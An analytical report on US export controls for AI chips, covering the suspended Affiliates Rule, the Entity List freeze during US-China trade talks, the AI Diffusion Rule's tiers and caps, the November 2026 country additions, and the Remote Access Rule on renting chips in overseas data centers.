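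China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China, and within weeks carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of stoppages. Honda cut production in North America. China began to exempt civilian shipments after a truce with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The dispute between Nexperia and Wingtech continued.

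The Affiliates Rule was not solely to blame, since the Dutch had their own complaints about Nexperia's management. But the reasons for listing Wingtech had little to do with the car industry or the Dutch government. Albertson and colleagues write that Washington has used the Entity List against China partly because it applies pressure without provoking an outsized response. Extending the list to every majority-owned affiliate made such a response more likely.

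### The truce

China's Commerce Ministry objected to the rule at once, calling it "extremely egregious" and accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"* reproduces the ministry's statement. In October 2025, China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths, the metals that carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

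Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would pause the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade negotiations (Fox, 2025, *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the "Affiliates Rule"*). China paused its October controls for a year in return. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the American pause one of the administration's "key concessions". The rule had been in force for six weeks when the pause began.

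*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does not mention China or a trade deal. To explain the suspension, BIS wrote only that it would "continue to evaluate" the security and foreign policy interests involved. The document also set the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

In November 2026, days before the suspension was due to expire, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. By contrast, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson tied China's own extensions to the eighth round of trade talks, according to *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), both from the state news agency Xinhua. The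 two governments had held that round in New York and Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

| Suspended measure | Government | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths and other goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on trade and new investment by 11 US organizations | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
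| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organizations | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Controls on sales of a group of minerals to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The rare-earth date comes from *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. China added the last item on 24 November, according to *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (The News International, 2026). Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

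### A halt to new listings

The truce also seems to have stopped additions to the list. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added companies every 35 days on average. It added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher 2026, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

The committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List that BIS then didn't add, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. At least 75 Chinese companies in advanced chips, chipmaking tools and AI had passed the committee, so these fields probably accounted for most of the unlisted companies. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down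 in Poland. The sources said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. BIS didn't answer Reuters' question about the delay, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

The Entity List becomes less effective when it isn't updated, because listed companies can change their names. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. With the Affiliates Rule suspended and new listings stopped, BIS no longer had an automatic or manual way to keep up with such companies.

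### Security as a bargaining chip

In September 2025, after consulting the Defense Department and others, BIS wrote that the old ownership test did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later it returned to that test, without claiming that the danger had passed or that the new rule had been a mistake. A SMIC subsidiary is no safer to supply when trade talks are going well, so the talks are the best explanation for the timing, although the official text doesn't mention them.

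Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the freeze on listings shows trade policy "overshadowing" a critical security tool. A better defense of the freeze than the one BIS published is that American weapons makers need Chinese rare earths, and a government may reasonably let some restricted technology reach Chinese subsidiaries to keep those supplies coming. On that view, the administration traded one security interest for another. But this defense applies only to the rare earths part of the truce, which also involved tariffs and ordinary commerce.

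The rule's return now depends on a date that both governments set around their negotiations, so an exporter trying to guess whether it will have to trace its customers' owners after 10 January 2027 would do better to follow the trade talks than the evidence of diversion. None of this proves that BIS wrote the rule as a bargaining chip. The evasion was an old problem, and the committee's members had reasons unrelated to tariffs for wanting it fixed.

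## Countries beyond China

The Affiliates Rule would have extended export controls on goods of every kind to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. BIS has done this for AI chips since 2023, and since then it has also required licenses for exports to whole countries. An ownership test works only if the seller can find out who is behind the buyer, which a smuggler will try to hide. A destination test is much easier to apply, but it also affects every honest buyer in the country.

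### More than 40 countries in one rule

The October 2022 chip controls applied to shipments to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023. That summer, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun requiring licenses for some A100 and H100 chips bound for other places, including parts of the Middle East. In October 2023, BIS added a wider license requirement to its public rules, covering Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

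D:5 is the arms embargo group. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Pakistan. BIS exempted any country that was also in group A:5 or A:6, which contain allies and other countries that it trusts more. Israel, for example, was exempt because it was in A:6 as well as D:4. Particle.news' *Trump Administration Proposes Stricter AI Chip Controls for Malaysia and Thailand* reports that the requirement covered China and more than 40 other countries.

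BIS reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the other countries. A Saudi oil company therefore needed a license to buy H100s but could expect to get one, and officials learned from the application where the chips were going.

The same rule introduced the headquarters test. Suppose a Beijing company owned a holding company in Singapore, which owned a data center operator in Malaysia. An exporter would have needed a license to sell controlled chips to the operator because the operator's "ultimate parent" was in China, even though neither Singapore nor Malaysia was in the three groups.

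### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send data-center chips in the top tier of controls, 3A090.a, to any country. BIS explained in the rule that its earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips away from certain countries. It now wanted to control large numbers of chips going to any country, because developers need thousands of them in one cluster to train the most advanced models. The rule also controlled the weights of some of those models.

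Exceptions and review policies divided the world into three groups. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls them tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for 3A090.a chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 US partners | No license for companies headquartered and located in these countries, if they make certain promises |
| 2 | All countries not in the other tiers | Licenses up to a national cap, with other routes for small orders and trusted companies |
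| 3 | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A German company buying for a data center in Germany had to certify, among other things, that it wouldn't pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. Once the company had received the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s, a copy of the certificate also had to go to BIS.

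This exception, too, depended on where a company was headquartered. A company headquartered in Singapore, a second-tier country, couldn't use it to equip a data center in Germany.

### National caps, converted into chips

BIS set the cap for each second-tier country at 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

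CSIS uses a slightly more exact TPP and gets 49,901 chips, which it estimates would cost about $1.25 billion. Applications within the cap had a presumption of approval. Once a country reached the cap, BIS would refuse further applications. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer count toward the cap.

The cap wasn't the most that a country could import, because BIS provided several routes with separate limits:

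| Route for a second-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the buyer's government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country through 2027 | 100,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 5.06 billion per company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 |

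The small-order exception would have covered most universities and ordinary businesses, although the exporter would have had to give BIS a certificate from the buyer. Another exception would have let private companies receive chips for designing, manufacturing or storing AI hardware, so a server factory in Malaysia could have kept assembling machines for customers elsewhere without using up Malaysia's cap.

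The national cap, like the thresholds for individual chips, is fixed in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. It equals about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its B300s. A country would still get the same total computing power, but it would fall further behind countries without a cap.

### Trusted data centers

A company that wanted a large cluster in a second-tier country could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into two types.

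"National" status was available to companies from the first and second tiers, and covered one country at a time. The limit for each company rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Several companies could qualify in one country, and these chips didn't count toward the national cap. Three validated companies could together have owned almost a million H100s in India by 2027, nearly 20 times the country's ordinary cap. Companies with this status had to meet strict security rules and tell BIS about their business with Chinese government and military organizations. CSIS expected many applicants to struggle with these requirements because they relied on cheap Chinese networking equipment.

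"Universal" status was for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside the third tier, but they could keep no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with 1 million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in the second tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

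### The case for worldwide licensing

BIS required licenses worldwide mainly to prevent diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places where exporters needed no license. The headquarters test already covered openly Chinese subsidiaries, but it did little to stop front companies that hid their owners. With a worldwide requirement, BIS could review any large order before the chips shipped, whoever the buyer claimed to be.

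It also had the broader aim of influencing where companies train the most advanced AI. BIS set the limits for national validated companies to keep their clusters about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Sullivan had rejected this kind of sliding scale for China, but BIS now proposed one for countries that are not US adversaries: India, Switzerland and Poland.

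BIS argued that the rule was still narrow because it affected only the frontier of AI and left most trade in chips "largely unimpeded". The exceptions partly support this, since few second-tier companies wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year. But the controls now went well beyond the few military challengers that Sullivan had spoken of at Brookings. The limits on trusted companies do not seem to have been only a measure against smuggling, because BIS applied them even to companies that had passed its security checks.

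### Objections from partners and industry

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about the limits on the others, which share a single market with the ten. CSIS predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine, would feel the slight "bitterly".

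CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which would have ranked it third in the world. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. But BIS worries about Chinese companies leasing data center space abroad, and CSIS named Malaysia as a key destination for them. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of capacity by 2027.

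The rule arguably had little effect on most countries, because more than three quarters of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the 18 partner countries. But CSIS argued that telling a country it may not try to lead in AI is different from telling it that it was never likely to. It wrote that "small yard, high fence" had become "a global regulatory ordinance", and thought second-tier countries might gradually build their own systems that depended less on the United States.

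However, some second-tier countries stood to gain. Since 2023, the UAE had needed a license for every controlled data-center chip, and the new exceptions would have let its companies buy modest numbers without one.

The industry objected to the process as well as the limits. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade association for American chip companies, warned that the rule could cause American firms to lose markets to foreign competitors. The association didn't oppose export controls in general, and its formal comments that April began by calling them an important tool for national security (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

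### On the books but not enforced

In May 2025, under the second Trump administration, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. The administration was responding to complaints from technology companies and foreign governments, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). The headline was premature, because the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

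There was still no replacement in early June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had examined whether the announcement, a promise not to enforce a rule, was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

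The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the start of a process and told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement. On 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO agreed that the planned rescission wasn't final, so the department didn't yet have to submit it to Congress. But GAO concluded that the department should have submitted the decision not to enforce, because that decision was final, applied to everyone, and suspended licensing and reporting duties that companies would otherwise have had.

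Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, had the decision printed in the Congressional Record. GAO couldn't order BIS to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but its opinion left exporters in an awkward position. An exporter selling H100s to a bank in Brazil, for example, was relying on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that no legally valid action had excused them from complying.

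### Did Chinese subsidiaries have a gap?

BIS's announcement that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule also raised doubts about the older headquarters test, which dated from 2023. The rule had moved that test, for the strongest chips only, into the section with the new worldwide requirement, so exporters could reasonably ask whether the pause covered the test too. The test for weaker chips in 3A090.b had stayed where it was, so there was more doubt about an H100 for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia than about a slower chip for the same buyer.

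The Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied everywhere and explained that the pause covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added. But genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice".

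A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023", which would mean there was never a gap. The law firm Greenberg Traurig read the law similarly in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but added that some companies may have thought the pause was broader.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a think tank that wants stronger controls, argues that the Commerce Department had "partially suspended" its controls on sales to Chinese companies. It also reads the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips to such companies illicitly. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a sale under a suspended control would not ordinarily be illicit.

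BIS has the better legal argument, since a decision not to enforce new requirements need not affect old ones. But it let the confusion last for a year, and its promise to data center operators makes the most sense if some of them already had chips that the guidance called into question. In practice, there was probably a gap for sellers who read the pause broadly, though it is less clear how many chips went through it.

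### Five more countries

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster explains that this restored the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In the same rule, BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Particle.news had reported an earlier draft that named only Malaysia and Thailand.

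The requirement doesn't apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the parties meet reporting requirements. Chinese-owned buyers in these countries already needed licenses under the headquarters test. The new requirement therefore mainly affects everyone else:

| Buyer of H100s for its own use in Malaysia | Before November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
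|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License | License |
| Subsidiary of an American company | No license | No license, with reporting |
| Malaysian company | No license | License |
| Subsidiary of a Japanese company | No license | License |

BIS could defend this as a way to catch front companies, since a Chinese buyer posing as a Malaysian one now needs a license anyway. BIS can also punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one if chips go missing. But the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over Japanese and European competitors. The Diffusion Rule treated these companies much more equally, and would have let a Japanese company with universal status build in Malaysia on nearly the same terms as an American one.

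Small local buyers may also be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, which would have let them import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS removed several of the rule's exceptions, although Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the one for manufacturing.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, require new chip licenses, lower their standing in the export control system or add the companies involved to the Entity List. The country list therefore lets Washington press other governments to police their own companies.

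Singapore had been in Country Group A:6 in 2023, and membership in that group had spared Israel from the earlier expansion. Singapore's government responded cautiously, with two ministries saying in a joint statement on 17 November that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the talks hadn't stopped every new restriction aimed at China.

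### Foreign-made chips everywhere

In November 2026, BIS also kept a less visible part of the Diffusion Rule, which had widened the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Under the 2023 version, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology came under US rules if it was bound for a country in the three D groups or for a company with a parent in D:5 or Macau. The Diffusion Rule replaced the list of countries with "worldwide", so the rule now covers such a chip wherever it is bound.

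An H100 that goes from Taiwan to Japan is therefore subject to the EAR, although the seller usually doesn't need a license. But if BIS adds another country to its list, the license requirement can cover foreign-made chips sent there without BIS changing the foreign direct product rule again. The worldwide scope also supports BIS's new restriction on data centers, in any country, that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

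### How the map has changed

| Date | Countries whose buyers generally need a license for top-tier chips | Buyers in other countries who need one because of their ownership |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | None |
| November 2023 | China and more than 40 others, in D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Macau | Companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau |
| January 2025, as written | All countries, with exceptions for 18 partners, small orders and trusted companies | Covered by the worldwide requirement |
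| May 2025 to November 2026, as BIS says it enforced the rules | Same as November 2023 | Same as November 2023 |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Same as November 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Same as November 2023 |

The largest lasting expansion came in 2023. The controls now cover far fewer countries than under the better-known Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and India, Poland and Switzerland again face neither caps nor a general license requirement. The controls cover only five more countries than in 2023, but those five include some of the places where companies most want to build data centers, so the number of countries understates the effect on trade.

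BIS has also widened its grounds for including a country. The first controls covered China because of its own military ambitions, and the countries added in 2023 already belonged to groups that BIS had created for security reasons. BIS added the latest five because of what other people might do with chips there.

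## Renting controlled chips through overseas data centers

A company can rent an AI chip in someone else's data center and use it over the internet. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Japan or Malaysia that it couldn't buy, and neither it nor the data center needed a US license for the rental.

### Why renting wasn't an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a data center exports none of these to a customer when it runs the customer's calculations on its own chips and sends back only the results. BIS took a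 similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server but couldn't download it.

These opinions are much older than the AI chip controls, and the October 2022 rules left them in place. The 2023 headquarters test addressed only part of the problem. A seller needed a license to supply H100s for Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia, but nobody needed one if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to Alibaba.

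Export controls could reasonably treat renting chips differently from buying them, because a renter can lose access at any time and the operator at least knows who is paying. But a developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the contract ends, so for training, a few months of access may be worth nearly as much as ownership.

### How much computing Chinese companies rented

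BIS has no license records for counting these rentals because they did not require licenses. The best available figures are forecasts. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The 628 megawatts that CSIS expected ByteDance to lease by 2027 could power roughly 450,000 H100s if used entirely for AI, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power.

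Individual deals could also be large. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, for a data center in Jakarta. The company's customer was INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. No Chinese company owned the chips, so the arrangement appeared to be legal.

The case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, was less clear. It provides Chinese customers with computing from data centers in Southeast Asia, but US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Renting out the chips was lawful, but it begins the same way as smuggling them, with a purchase by a company outside China.

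### The threshold of 12 million

The Remote Access Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to send AI chips to an overseas data center if the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster says the rule covers both tiers of AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory.

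Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. For the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, the limit comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It is fixed, like the other TPP limits, so a customer can rent fewer chips as each chip gets faster.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
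| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so two racks are within the limit and three exceed it. The Jakarta data center's chips would have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit.

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data center in Osaka with 5,000 H100s and rents 750 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. At 15,800 per chip, the rented chips total 11.85 million, just below the limit, so the operator can keep buying chips without a license. If the developer rents another 20, the total rises to about 12.17 million and the new control applies. The other 4,230 chips don't count toward the limit because they serve other customers.

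The control may still affect customers from outside D:5 countries. It depends on the data center where a chip will be used, so once the Osaka site is over the limit, a supplier seems to need a license even for new chips that the operator has bought for a Japanese bank. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for customers from D:5 countries separate from everyone else's.

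In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so the limit could apply to each customer or to all of them together. If two unrelated Beijing developers each rent 500 H100s in Osaka, neither exceeds the 12 million limit alone, but a careful operator would count their combined total of 15.8 million, which does.

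A company could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was among the strongest open models at the end of 2024, on 759 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek's cluster had a total TPP of about 32 million, well over the limit. On 759 of the same chips, the training would have taken about five months. The limit would therefore slow the training of a model like V3 without preventing it, but it would be a much greater obstacle to training a model at the current frontier or running one for millions of users.

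### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Beijing developer rents 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo. Each site provides only 6.32 million, but if the two are linked, the total is 12.64 million and the control applies.

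This test restricts training more effectively than it restricts running models. Chips that train a model together need a connection that would make their sites count as linked. To run a finished model, a company can put a copy in each of ten unconnected data centers and send each question to whichever is free. With 750 H100s in each, it could use 7,500 without exceeding the limit at any site. This is a gap in the controls because BIS says it wants to prevent restricted companies from running advanced models as well as training them.

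### What the seller has to know

Under the EAR, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is aware that it is highly likely, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company ignored obvious facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If the Osaka operator has publicly named a Beijing developer as its main customer, a distributor that sells it 2,000 H100s can't defend itself by saying it never asked who would use them.

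BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in D:5 countries own them directly or indirectly. An exporter therefore has to ask about its customer's customers and their owners. The Affiliates Rule also required research into ownership, but mainly into the owners of companies involved in the sale.

Whether a sale needs a license under this control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If the operator has no Chinese customers then and no plans for any, the sale doesn't need one. But if the operator later begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the operator, the owner or whoever makes the change must get a license. This applies even to a company that bought the chips secondhand and had nothing to do with the original export.

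The rule also withdraws the *de minimis* exemption, so companies can't avoid the control by putting American chips into a foreign-made product. The exemption counts only American parts that would need a license for the destination. Most buyers in Japan don't need a license for AI chips, so without this change, the American chips in a foreign-made server bound for Osaka might not have counted.

### License review and the exemption for recommender systems

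BIS will review rental applications case by case, which is sometimes more lenient than its policy on purchases. If Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy 1,000 H200s, the application faces a presumption of denial, but there is no such presumption if a Japanese operator wants to rent the subsidiary the same number in Osaka. BIS may have wanted to keep the chips with operators that can monitor customers or cut them off. But until it has decided some applications, companies can only guess how much the difference in wording matters.

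The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network shows next. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Chinese online retailers with customers abroad. It is one of the few exemptions in the chip controls for a harmless commercial use.

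The same chips can recommend videos or develop language models. ByteDance does both, and some newer recommender systems use the same kind of neural network as language models. A data center operator can measure how many chips a customer is using and how much power they draw, but it usually can't see the customer's code. Unless the customer grants access, the operator may have to rely largely on the customer's word that its H100s are only recommending videos.

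### Controlling the use of the chip

BIS put the new requirement among its "end-use" controls, which restrict otherwise permitted shipments because of what the recipient will do with the goods. The controlled item is still the physical chip, and renting out its computing power to a Chinese company is the use that triggers the license requirement. BIS didn't declare that the rental itself is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

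This method is simple to apply to new shipments but harder to apply to later changes of use, because the chips may already be in Osaka when the Beijing developer signs its contract. But the EAR define a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. BIS can therefore treat the operator as making a transfer even though the chips have not moved.

The rule applies to overseas data centers but not to rentals within the United States. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia, the chips stay in the United States, so there is no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese developer could therefore face fewer restrictions under this control by renting from an American data center than from a Japanese one. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend the law to remote access itself.

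The January 2026 policy on H200 sales already required exporters to identify certain remote users, but only for chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed for China. The new rule extends this supervision to data centers that may have no other connection with China. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since the same companies already needed licenses to obtain the chips. That fairly describes the aim, but the older controls applied when a restricted company acquired a chip, while the new rule also restricts which customers a Japanese company may serve with chips it already owns.

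### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers that were providing more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. Applying by that date is not enough. Other agencies normally have 30 days just to make their recommendations, so an operator that waits until January to apply may run out of time.

BIS warns that operators without a license will "face future export restrictions", rather than simply saying that they would be breaking the law. This is possibly because an operator who leaves an old contract unchanged doesn't make a new export or transfer, which weakens the legal basis for requiring a license. BIS can still refuse to let that operator buy more chips.

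The status of the older contracts is disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about past deployments that gave remote access to Chinese companies. One possible ground for dispute is the headquarters test, which covers chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. That clearly includes chips the company buys. It might also include chips that an operator buys specifically to rent to that company, although that reading would be hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions.

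Operators with large Chinese customers now have a date instead of the open-ended reprieve that BIS gave in May 2026. They can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests addressing the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

### Responses from companies and governments

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected all Chinese developers to have less advanced computing, "no matter when you actually started leasing", and said Tencent would probably have to delay training the next versions of its models. Alibaba said it was still assessing the consequences, but warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. ABC News also quotes James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, as saying that Chinese AI companies still depend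 heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the rule cuts off a large part of their access.

These statements suggest that the rented computing mattered, though companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the effect of a rule. The Institute for Progress forecast gives a rough upper limit on the loss. If China would otherwise have had a third of its AI computing overseas in 2027, losing all of it would leave Chinese companies with two thirds of the computing they expected. The actual loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant licenses, recommender systems are exempt and companies can still rent below the threshold. Some may also replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, as far as Chinese factories can supply them.

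China objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the text. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for the United States applying American law to conduct in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

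The complaint about jurisdiction has some force here. In the Osaka example, the operator is Japanese, the contract is with a Chinese company, the chips came from Taiwan and the work takes place in Japan. The connection to the United States is that the chips are the product of American technology. Washington had already used this connection to stop foundries from making Huawei's chips, but now applies it to a service as well as the sale of goods.

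Other governments said less. Singapore said cautiously that it was studying the rule, soon after confirming its own investigation of Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Both countries earn money from data centers but also want continued access to American chips, so they have a reason to avoid an open dispute.

### Who will enforce it

The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be even when investigators are looking for physical chips. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", according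 to ABC News.

That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. This dispute may help explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule themselves. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must still process the licenses and find the violations.

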